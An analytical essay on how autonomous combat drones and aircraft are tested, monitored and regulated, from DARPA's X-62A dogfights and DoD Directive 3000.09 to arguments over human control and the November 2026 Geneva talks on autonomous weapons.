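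DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme in the United States shows how much work remains after software succeeds in a simulator. In 2020, the programme set software against a human pilot in five simulated dogfights, and the software won them all. DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft types and has a cockpit for safety pilots. DARPA said in April 2024 that teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Those flights included the first dogfights between an aircraft controlled by machine-learning software and a crewed F-16, in September 2023.

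A formal proof shows mathematically that a program satisfies a stated rule for every input the rule covers. For a lost-link routine, engineers might prove that the aircraft always turns for home while it has enough fuel to arrive with its reserve. One proof can cover every combination of fuel, position and speed, which flight tests cannot. But the guarantee depends on an accurate fuel gauge and headwind estimate. Trying to prove that no taxi command exceeds 20 knots would have exposed the Global Hawk's faulty plan, but only if somebody had thought to write that rule.

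Proof is much less useful for verifying target recognition, because nobody can write a complete definition of a tank in terms of pixels. Engineers can sometimes prove that slightly brightening one picture won't change its label. But a net over the vehicle or a different camera angle changes the picture far more than such proofs usually cover.

### Run-time monitors and the X-62A

A run-time monitor is a simple, separately checked program that overrides a complex one nearing a set limit. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger in time and responds safely, but they don't have to predict everything the complex program might do.

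The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out.

A simplified calculation shows when it has to act. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, it loses 188 metres before it starts to pull up. A pull of 5 g leaves about 4 g to bend the path after countering gravity:

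radius of the pull-up = 250² / (4 × 9.81) = 1,593 metres

height lost in the pull-up = 1,593 × (1 − cos 30°) = 213 metres

The monitor therefore has to take over at least 400 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. Engineers can check this height for every speed and dive angle, and it is the same whether an unconscious pilot or faulty software caused the dive. They also have to limit unnecessary interventions, because a sudden pull-up during an attack could make the pilot lose the target or expose the aircraft to fire. The monitor would not react to a mast missing from the terrain map.

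The X-62A's testers relied on flight limits and on safety pilots who could switch off the learned software. DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, even though the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is good evidence that learned software can fly close to another aircraft under supervision, but the sample is small. Even if one unchanged version had completed all 21 flights without a failure, that would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent.

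Armed unmanned aircraft have no safety pilot, so a monitor would have to do more of this work. It could keep the aircraft inside a marked area, stop it from attacking after a deadline, or block weapons release when the aircraft's position is uncertain. Each rule depends on data the monitor can check, so a spoofed satellite signal could defeat the area limit unless the aircraft had another source of position data.

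Choosing the right target is harder to monitor, because no stored map shows which trucks are military. A monitor that could tell an army truck from a bus would itself be a recogniser, and could make the same kinds of error as the program it checks. If the two learned from similar pictures, they could both misidentify the same bus. Butler and Finelli raise this objection to relying on several versions of a program.

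### Flight tests of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Earlier American tests had shown that software could keep an unmanned aircraft within set limits. In 2021, the Air Force's Skyborg project flew the same autonomy software on two drones, a Kratos Mako and a General Atomics Avenger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, both followed navigation commands and stayed within their airspace and performance limits.

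The Air Force announced the first flights of its two competing Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 it said it was installing mission software from other suppliers, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, through a common, government-owned interface. The interface makes it easier to replace the mission software without rebuilding the flight controls. Testers can then test the new mission software more thoroughly, but they still have to check that it works with the flight controls.

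Later in 2026 the service announced a live-fire test and said that only a human operator decides on each weapon release. Under that rule, testers have to show that a fighter pilot can judge the unmanned aircraft's targets while flying another jet, and that the aircraft withholds fire if the link fails before the pilot authorises release. They don't have to show that the aircraft can choose targets alone.

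These official announcements report milestones. A successful shot shows that the system can work under conditions its testers chose, but estimating a failure rate requires a count of all comparable flights, including failures. Even after fifty flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 5 per cent.

Hayhurst and colleagues proposed a different check before combat, in which commanders would rate the data behind the aircraft's software on seven points, including security, labelling and how well it fits the expected surroundings. They noted that the Army still judged the readiness of its Patriot units only by maintenance and equipment replacement, even though Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft. The ratings would expose stale or poorly protected data, but software can still make bad decisions when its data is good.

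### Staged fielding and combat data

Armies can start with less testing if they restrict where and how they use an aircraft. If they fix 20 of the 30 conditions, such as by allowing attacks only at sea, in daylight and in clear weather, 1,024 combinations remain instead of a billion. If the system performs well, they can allow it to operate in harder conditions, and they could limit each permission to particular areas. However, success at one stage is only weak evidence about the next, since software that has made ten thousand faultless attacks on warships might still fail to find a rocket launcher in a village.

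The Pentagon already allows something similar for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that permits temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when enemy drones are already killing soldiers. The memo doesn't cover attack aircraft, and a gun that fires at drones over a base puts fewer bystanders at risk than an aircraft searching a road.

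Combat data come from real enemies and real weather, often in quantities no test range could match. They are most useful for finding faults and less reliable for calculating failure rates, because crews tend to recover records from the flights that went well and the enemy adapts. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend stationing electronic warfare specialists near the front to study what each aircraft detected and load corrections directly, without using a vulnerable link. This would shorten a process that could once take months, though some faults would still be discovered only after they had caused deaths.

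### What US policy requires

The US rules require much of this evidence but set no numerical standard for it. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, so a weapon fooled by a decoy has failed even though the enemy caused the error. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, but the directive doesn't specify whether this means 1 failure in 100 missions or 1 in 100,000.

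Several provisions address the difficulties of war directly:

- If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. An aircraft without a link can only do the former.
- Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram learned software with new data.
- After the first operational tests, the services must test further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. A change in how the system moves between its operating states may require a retest of the whole system.
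- The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process and added a working group but set no major new limits on developing such weapons.

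Another revision appears to be overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered it on 5 June, set a deadline of 3 September and requires a review every year after that. No public report of a new text had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, but the 2023 version is the latest publicly available.

A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth to warn that a rushed revision could shorten testing. He asked what would protect American troops and civilians from mistaken attacks, and whether enemies might provoke such attacks to make the US lose its foreign bases. The second question goes beyond the usual worry about malfunctions, because an enemy who could reliably trigger a mistake could choose when and where it happened.

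MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes separate guidance for the software's code, in force since 8 September 2026. The guidance treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety. Code review can catch faulty code, but it cannot catch an image-recognition model that learned the wrong patterns from its training images.

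International rules are unlikely to add a stricter standard soon. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing a Washington Post report, wrote that American and Russian delegates got requirements for predictable and reliable behaviour removed from a draft United Nations text in September 2026.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Directive 3000.09 gives several duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, judges whether the results meet its standards, and sets rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The armed services conduct most of the tests, so the office's main role is to review them independently.

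In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He described the lost functions as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The order halved the office's staff but left its legal duties in place. The quality of a test plan doesn't depend only on staff size, but learned software creates extra work each time it changes, and the contractors had supplied much of the technical analysis. The cut is most likely to reduce independent checking, particularly of repeated updates that a service would prefer to treat as minor.

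New organisations may take over some of the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (October 2026), the office that manages unmanned systems is responsible for development testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic systems with its own authority over operational tests. Bringing testers and users together could help them repair faults sooner after finding them, but an organisation judged by how quickly it deploys drones has a reason to accept weak test evidence.

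### The comparison with mines and missiles

Supporters of autonomous aircraft can fairly object that armies have never had perfect evidence of how other weapons will behave. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and a missile can lock on to the wrong ship. If an army bans a drone until testers have covered a billion combinations of conditions, its troops may fire unguided shells instead and kill more bystanders. It is therefore sensible to compare the drone with the weapon it would replace, under the same conditions.

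That comparison doesn't always favour the drone, because a drone that searches a larger area has many more chances to make a mistake. Suppose there are 20 harmless objects per square kilometre, and the software in both weapons has a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking any one of them. A missile that searches one square kilometre around a known target has about a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking a harmless object. A drone that searches 50 square kilometres passes 1,000 harmless objects and has nearly a 10 per cent chance of attacking at least one. To match the missile's risk, the drone's software would need an error rate per object about 50 times lower.

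Older weapons are also often easier to test. A factory can fire a sample of fuses from each batch, and the rest will probably behave similarly because they share a design and the enemy can do little to change how they work. Some guided missiles are more like drones because an enemy can deceive their sensors. The directive reflects this by covering guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, but they are a poor precedent for accepting weak evidence because they have injured civilians for decades after the wars ended.

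## The arguments for human control, for independence and for limits set in advance

An air force can keep people in control of each attack if it doubts its software, or let the software act alone if it doubts its communication links. It can also set limits before launch on where and when the software may act. Writers have argued for each of these choices since 2014, and some premises in each argument are much stronger than others.

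### Byrnes's case for machine pilots

In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014), then a US Air Force captain, argued that autonomous aircraft will outfly crewed fighters, and that an air force that rejects them on emotional grounds takes a strategic risk. He made his case with an imaginary aircraft, the FQ-X, which would be small and very hard to detect. It would close to gun range and hit a chosen spot on the enemy's engine.

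1. Air combat is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the pilot who completes it faster and more accurately wins.

This is Boyd's loop, and it fits a gunfight better than a missile duel. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus. Two jets closing at 500 metres per second come 125 metres nearer in a quarter of a second, which matters at gun range. A missile fired from 50 km away at 1,000 metres per second takes 50 seconds to arrive, so a quarter of a second hardly matters. The FQ-X therefore has to get close without being hit. Byrnes relied partly on metamaterials, synthetic structures that bend radar waves around an object, but no air force has shown a fighter hidden in this way.

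2. A machine will do every step of the cycle better than a person.

Byrnes cited a 2008 experiment in which a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former F-15 pilot, had software learn by itself to manoeuvre into a firing position. Kreuzer (2015), another Air Force officer, replied in *Nightfall and the Cloud* that such software only ran calculations for specific scenarios. Kreuzer added that people had kept predicting since the 1940s that real artificial intelligence was about a generation away.

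DARPA's dogfights have since supported Byrnes on flying, but Kreuzer's other objection has held up better. Programmers' assumptions about terrain, weather and the enemy limit what the software takes into account, while a person can use information nobody planned for. Kreuzer accepted that software could fly like a junior pilot if combat followed the textbook, so confidence in it should depend on how closely the next war resembles the expected one.

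3. Machine pilots share what they learn and never get out of practice.

When a veteran pilot dies, a beginner has to learn the same skills from scratch. The FQ-X would send what it learned to other aircraft almost immediately, even from a fight it lost. It could also sit in storage without losing skill, whereas budget cuts of $591 million had grounded 17 crewed squadrons and damaged their readiness.

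However, Byrnes also wanted the aircraft to be able to switch off its data links during a fight to avoid detection. It couldn't share what it had learned until it switched them back on, and if it was shot down first, the lesson would be lost. An aircraft that changes its software during a battle is also running a version that nobody has tested, and it can pass on a mistake as quickly as a lesson. A stored aircraft does keep its skills, but they are suited to the enemy of the year it went into storage.

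4. Machine-piloted fighters cost much less.

Byrnes compared a $300,000 missile with two cannon rounds at $20. The comparison leaves out the risk of getting close enough to use the cannon. If an FQ-X cost $30 million and the enemy destroyed one aircraft every 20 fights, each fight would cost an average of $1.5 million in lost aircraft, the price of five missiles.

Kreuzer expected unmanned aircraft to be some percentage cheaper than crewed ones, far short of ten times cheaper, because they become more expensive as they become more capable. A Reaper cost about $11 million, while estimates for its jet-powered successor, the Avenger, were around $35 million. A Global Hawk cost $40,600 per flying hour in 2010, more than the crewed U-2 it was meant to replace, although the figure had fallen to $18,900 by 2013. Kreuzer also saw political disadvantages. Before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia,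 Georgia lost four drones to hostile fire, and a United Nations investigation blamed Russia for the shooting and Georgia for flying the drones. Kreuzer thought Russia would have faced much more condemnation if the aircraft had carried pilots.

5. People can keep the decision to kill without giving up the machine's speed.

Byrnes divided a fight into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and proposed a separate level of autonomy for each phase. The aircraft would contact its operator only when the moral question outweighed the risk of detection. Or it could fire freely at unmanned aircraft but need an operator's consent to take a human life.

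If the operator had to consent in the last phase, the satellite delay of 0.5 to 2 seconds would come at the worst time. An opponent flying at 250 metres per second would cover 125 to 500 metres in that delay, not counting the operator's reaction time. Consent before the aircraft closes in avoids the delay, but the operator then decides without the best view of the target. A rule that protects only crewed aircraft requires software that can tell which aircraft are crewed, and it gives the enemy a good reason to jam the link around its own pilots.

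Byrnes recalled that in 1994 US fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, and that nobody went to jail. He concluded that commanders have to settle who is responsible before they use such a weapon.

### Pietrucha's case for crewed fighters and Scharre's reply

In *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*, Pietrucha (2015), a US Air Force colonel who had flown 156 combat missions, argued that unmanned aircraft were nowhere near replacing fighters and might never do so. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, responded in War on the Rocks with *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*.

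1. Only a fully autonomous aircraft could replace a crewed fighter, because remote control is too slow and the enemy can attack its link.

Scharre called full autonomy a mirage, since even human pilots act under orders and rules of engagement. He argued instead for "operationally relevant autonomy", meaning enough autonomy to do a useful task under realistic conditions. Software would handle routine work, and people would make the decisions that depend on context. The aircraft would find possible targets and send still pictures of them for a person to approve. Still pictures need much less radio capacity than video.

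His example was a grainy 12-kilobyte picture from an F-15 strike in Iraq, clear enough to tell a tank from a bus. He wrote that a 1990s modem running at 56,000 bits per second could send two such pictures a second, but he seems to have confused bytes with bits:

time per picture = 12,000 bytes × 8 / 56,000 bits per second = 1.7 seconds

Two pictures a second would need 192,000 bits per second, still only a twenty-sixth of the 5 million that compressed video takes. In the earlier example of a jammed video link, the sender would need about 1 MHz of bandwidth instead of 26 MHz, so Scharre's point holds despite the error.

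He acknowledged that the pictures are too coarse for finding people. He expected the United States to face serious jamming mainly in wars against well-equipped states, where it would be attacking military equipment. In Ukraine, drone crews face jamming while looking for individual soldiers, so these pictures help them less.

2. An aircraft has to cope with its own breakdowns, and software can't.

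In October 2012, a part that controlled a Predator's propeller overheated over Afghanistan. The remote pilot, following faulty training and a faulty checklist, briefly put the propeller into reverse, where it stuck. The pilot then had to crash the aircraft in empty terrain. Pietrucha reasoned that software would have followed the same checklist. That is probably true, but the software would then have done no worse than the pilot, and a single correction to the checklist would help both.

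As a test, he also asked whether you would put your family on a pilotless airliner across the Atlantic in winter. An aircraft with nobody on board doesn't have to be that safe. By Bookstaber's figures, reusable unmanned aircraft could be lost on about 9 per cent of flights before cruise missiles became cheaper.

3. A crew can change the plan in ways that nobody could program.

On 8 February 1968, two American F-4 Phantoms attacked bombers on the ground at Phuc Yen in North Vietnam. Enemy fire tore off part of the lead jet's left wing, stopped an engine and wounded the pilot, John Corder. The jet slowed from 600 knots to 180, too slow for its cluster bombs to be effective. Corder and his crewmate, Tracey Dorsett, used the emergency release to drop weapons and fuel tanks on one bomber, then came round again and dropped everything they had left on another. They disabled both bombers and later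 ejected over Laos, and rescuers picked them up.

It is hard to imagine software improvising like that. But Corder had put the chance of losing at least one of the two Phantoms at 100 per cent, and a commander with cheap unmanned aircraft might send ten and accept losing most of them. Improvisation matters most when aircraft are scarce and the target is urgent. One famous success also doesn't show how often crews in damaged aircraft manage to improvise.

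4. Choosing when to fire takes judgement about the consequences.

Pietrucha's best evidence is an incident on 17 April 1999, when an F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters said there was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clearer and the crew saw a tower, then recognised the building as a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

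Scharre agreed that machines were unlikely to match people at such decisions in the near term. People still make most of these decisions in Ukraine, according to the combat analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko. But the weapons officer watched the weapon's camera over a link and steered it from a distance, so the case supports human judgement without showing that the person has to sit in the attacking aircraft. Scharre noted that a 15-kilobyte picture was enough to recognise the church. His modem would have delivered about four such pictures in those nine seconds.

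5. An air force without fighter crews loses the experience that its next crews need.

Pietrucha had watched the recording of the church incident. Two weeks later he led four aircraft to a target, found another church in the crosshairs and ditched the weapons. Remote operators could learn that lesson from the recording too, but they would find it harder to learn what Corder knew from other crews, that a burning Phantom usually kept flying rather than exploding. Such knowledge would not be lost soon, since Scharre expected the crewed F-35 to stay in service through the 2040s.

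Scharre's own reason for wanting unmanned fighters was endurance. A fighter from Guam spends about three and a half hours flying to Taiwan and as long flying back, which leaves one hour there in an eight-hour sortie. An unmanned fighter that stayed up for 16 hours, refuelling in the air, would have nine:

crewed aircraft in the air to keep 16 on station = 16 × 8 / 1 = 128

unmanned aircraft in the air to keep 16 on station = 16 × 16 / 9 = 28

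Scharre's totals are higher, at more than 500 crewed fighters against fewer than 70 unmanned ones, presumably because they include aircraft on the ground. The advantage of unmanned aircraft is smaller when the base is closer. From a base one hour away, the same calculation gives 21 crewed fighters and 18 unmanned ones.

Pietrucha and Scharre agreed about more than the titles of their papers suggest. Pietrucha thought unmanned "consort" aircraft flying beside crewed fighters were almost feasible, and Scharre wanted human aviators to direct such aircraft and choose their targets. Kreuzer also favoured a mixed force. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, with its rule that a human operator decides on each weapon release, closely matches what all three could accept.

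### Carey's case for limits set before launch

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute law-of-war forum, West Point, August 2026) that the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead." He wants commanders to decide before launch how much a drone may do by itself in each place and for how long.

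1. Approving each attack takes a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare.

The Patriot shootdowns support this premise. But the operator needs all three only until they have chosen the target. Carey objects that with target lock, the operator's contribution often ends hundreds of metres from impact, but by then the operator has already chosen the target.

2. War takes all three away.

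Carey cites a belt about 25 km deep on each side of the front in Ukraine, where jamming routinely cuts links and operators report more engagements than they can properly review. He concedes that cables resist jamming and that quieter areas allow deliberate approval. These are large exceptions, since Ukraine's National Guard relies heavily on cable-guided drones. "Effectively dead" goes well beyond the evidence without figures for how often links fail before the operator has chosen a target.

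3. A safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because an operator who approves targets in seconds merely signs for the machine's choice.

A hasty check is nearly useless but not harmful in itself. In the earlier example, an operator who rejected only a tenth of the false alarms still slightly raised the share of correct attacks. The check does harm if commanders drop other precautions because somebody has approved the attack. Carey's worry is reasonable, since politicians do treat the phrase "human in the loop" as a guarantee. Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who said that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to remove that human when required.

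4. Responsibility has to rest on a decision that a commander actually makes, with enough time and information.

Under Carey's proposal, every boundary on the map has an author, a time stamp and an expiry time. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the area correctly and whether the drone should have been certified. They would learn more from these questions than from asking an operator about a three-second decision.

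But a good record doesn't protect anyone during the attack. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) objects that users of these weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where. A map with a time window narrows down the place and time, but the commander still won't know exactly who or what is there.

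5. Commanders already make such decisions when they choose a program and mark out an area, and an aircraft can obey both without a link.

On warships with the American Aegis air defence system, the commander selects rules for different threats and the system fires within them. Carey explains that choosing a program in this way is not enough for attack drones, because they move quickly over very different places and their programs can't be changed in flight once the communications link has failed. He therefore proposes tying the programs to a map. Testers would certify how reliably each type of drone carries out each program, and commanders would give each area a risk class and a maximum level of autonomy. The drone would switch programs when it crossed a stored boundary, and fall back to its most restrictive program when its time limit expired.

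The map is more convincing than the certificates. Armies have long used kill boxes and no-fire areas, though pilots sent into a kill box can usually look before they attack. The certificates would depend on tests, which can rule out only fairly high failure rates and go out of date when the enemy adapts.

### One flight over a village, a platoon and enemy ground

Carey gives the example of a drone that flies over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory in a single flight. Suppose it flies in a straight line at 30 metres per second, and the village is 8 to 9.5 km from the launch point, the platoon 12 to 12.5 km, and the enemy territory 15 to 20 km.

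| Area | Rule loaded before launch | If the link fails | If the map is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Attack only with an operator's approval | No attack | People who have left it lose its protection |
| Friendly platoon | No attack | No attack | Soldiers who have moved on lose its protection |
| Enemy ground | Software may attack vehicles until the window closes | The attack goes ahead | The drone may attack whoever has moved in |

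The scheme copes well with a lost link because the drone holds its fire over the village but still completes its mission over enemy ground. An ordinary lost-link routine applies the same response everywhere.

It also works, within limits, when satellite navigation is jammed. If the inertial system drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone's position could be wrong by 250 metres at the far edge of the platoon's area and by 300 metres where enemy ground begins. Planners can widen the protected areas by that much. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for an area where the error is too large, which would rule out many attacks close to friendly trenches.

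An old map is much more dangerous. Soldiers walking at 1.5 metres per second would take 28 minutes to cover the 2.5 km from the platoon's position to enemy ground. A family driving out of the village at 40 km/h would get there in just over eight minutes, about as long as the drone takes. So even if the commander confirmed at launch that the ground was empty, a car could be there when the drone arrived. A time limit short enough to rule out the car would expire before the drone could attack.

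A commander who learned of the car could withdraw the permission if the link were working, but a drone that has lost its link keeps the permission it had. Most of the danger comes from losing the link while the map is out of date, and jamming that cuts the link may also delay the reports that would have corrected the map.

Programming the weapon to attack fewer kinds of target would help. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time of the strike. This rule would protect the family's car as long as the software recognised it correctly, but not the platoon's own armoured vehicles.

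Keeping the map current takes a lot of work. An area of 20 by 20 km contains 400 squares of one square kilometre. If staff renew each square every 30 minutes, they must make about 13 decisions a minute. With squares 5 km wide, they would make about one every two minutes, but a square that large may well contain both a hamlet and a trench. Carey expects software to become better than people at classifying areas and would welcome machine-drafted maps, provided that people make the final designation. But a commander who approves 13 machine-drafted squares a minute would have too little time to judge each one, like an operator who approves targets in seconds.

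### How much a wrong strike counts

The choice between designs depends partly on how many correct strikes a wrong one outweighs. Take invented figures. A remotely piloted drone keeps its link in 40 per cent of missions and hits its target in 80 per cent of those, so it succeeds in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32 per cent of all missions. Assume for now that it never hits anything else. An independent drone hits the right target in 50 per cent of missions and a wrong one in 10 per cent. For every 100 missions:

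score = right strikes − weight × wrong strikes

The two designs score the same when a wrong strike counts for (50 − 32) / 10 = 1.8 right ones. The independent drone is better if the weight is lower, and remote control is better if it is higher.

Mixed designs change the ranking again. Suppose that in 60 per cent of missions the link lasts until the operator has marked a target, and that target lock then hits that target 80 per cent of the time and something else 5 per cent of the time. A drone following Carey's scheme works like the remotely piloted one while it has a link. In half of the missions where it loses the link, it is over ground where it is allowed to attack without an operator, and there it hits the right target 50 per cent of the time. It hits a wrong target 3 per cent of the time if the map is current and 20 per cent of the time if the map is old.

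| Design | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Score at weight 1 | At weight 5 | At weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Independent | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | −150 |
| Target lock | 48 | 3 | 45 | 33 | −12 |
| Carey's scheme, current map | 47 | 0.9 | 46.1 | 42.5 | 29 |
| Carey's scheme, old map | 47 | 6 | 41 | 17 | −73 |

The independent drone ranks first only if a wrong strike counts for less than about a third as much as a right one. Above that, Carey's scheme with a current map ranks first until a wrong strike counts for about 17 times as much as a right one, after which remote control does. With an old map, Carey's scheme falls behind remote control at 2.5 times, so the age of the map can matter more than the choice of design.

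Small changes to the assumptions also matter. If the link held in 62.5 per cent of missions, remote control would match the independent drone's 50 right strikes. Remote operators also make mistakes, as the Kabul strike showed. If they hit a wrong target in 5 per cent of the missions where the link holds, remote control produces 2 wrong strikes in 100 missions, and the weight at which the two are equal rises from 1.8 to 2.25.

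Somebody has to choose the weight. Carey reports that David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed that commanders assign such weights and that the machine record them, so that responsibility follows the person who set them. However, a single number can combine errors with very different consequences, such as wasting a drone on a plywood decoy and striking a bus, which may kill 40 people. The law of war also doesn't let a commander offset an attack on civilians by destroying enough tanks, so a high score can't make a design lawful.

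### What states decided in Geneva in November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states opened a five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Early on 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

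Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules immediately. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' existing draft, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a United Nations committee in October. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua. But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

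The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Washington proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. It had already complained about "politicized" statements by observers at a preparatory meeting in September, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

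Some of the arguments in Geneva resembled Pietrucha's. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, said that autonomous systems don't understand context as people do and are very likely to misidentify targets. Secretary-General António Guterres went further, saying that letting machines kill by themselves would cross "a moral red line". Better software could resolve Haines's objection but not Guterres's, which neither Byrnes nor Carey discusses at length.

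The experts' draft text was closer to Carey's position. As the ICRC described it in August, the draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. Commanders could meet part of that standard with limits on place and time. The ICRC wanted the text to also ban weapons that target people. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). American and Russian delegates reportedly got the reliability requirements removed that same month.

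Byrnes had warned that a rival might build such aircraft first. Campaigners attributed a similar motive to Russia and the United States, saying both wanted fewer restrictions on developing these weapons. Press reports of the conference describe the two governments' positions on procedure and legal form, but don't quote either delegation arguing that machines fight faster or better.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the new mandate would help states determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). To do that, states will first have to keep agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA saw no evidence that anyone was yet using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Red Cross says that autonomous weapons are already in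 use and spreading. A definition as broad as the Pentagon's could cover even Israel's Harpy, while a narrow one might exclude the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, because people had directed it to the petrol station.
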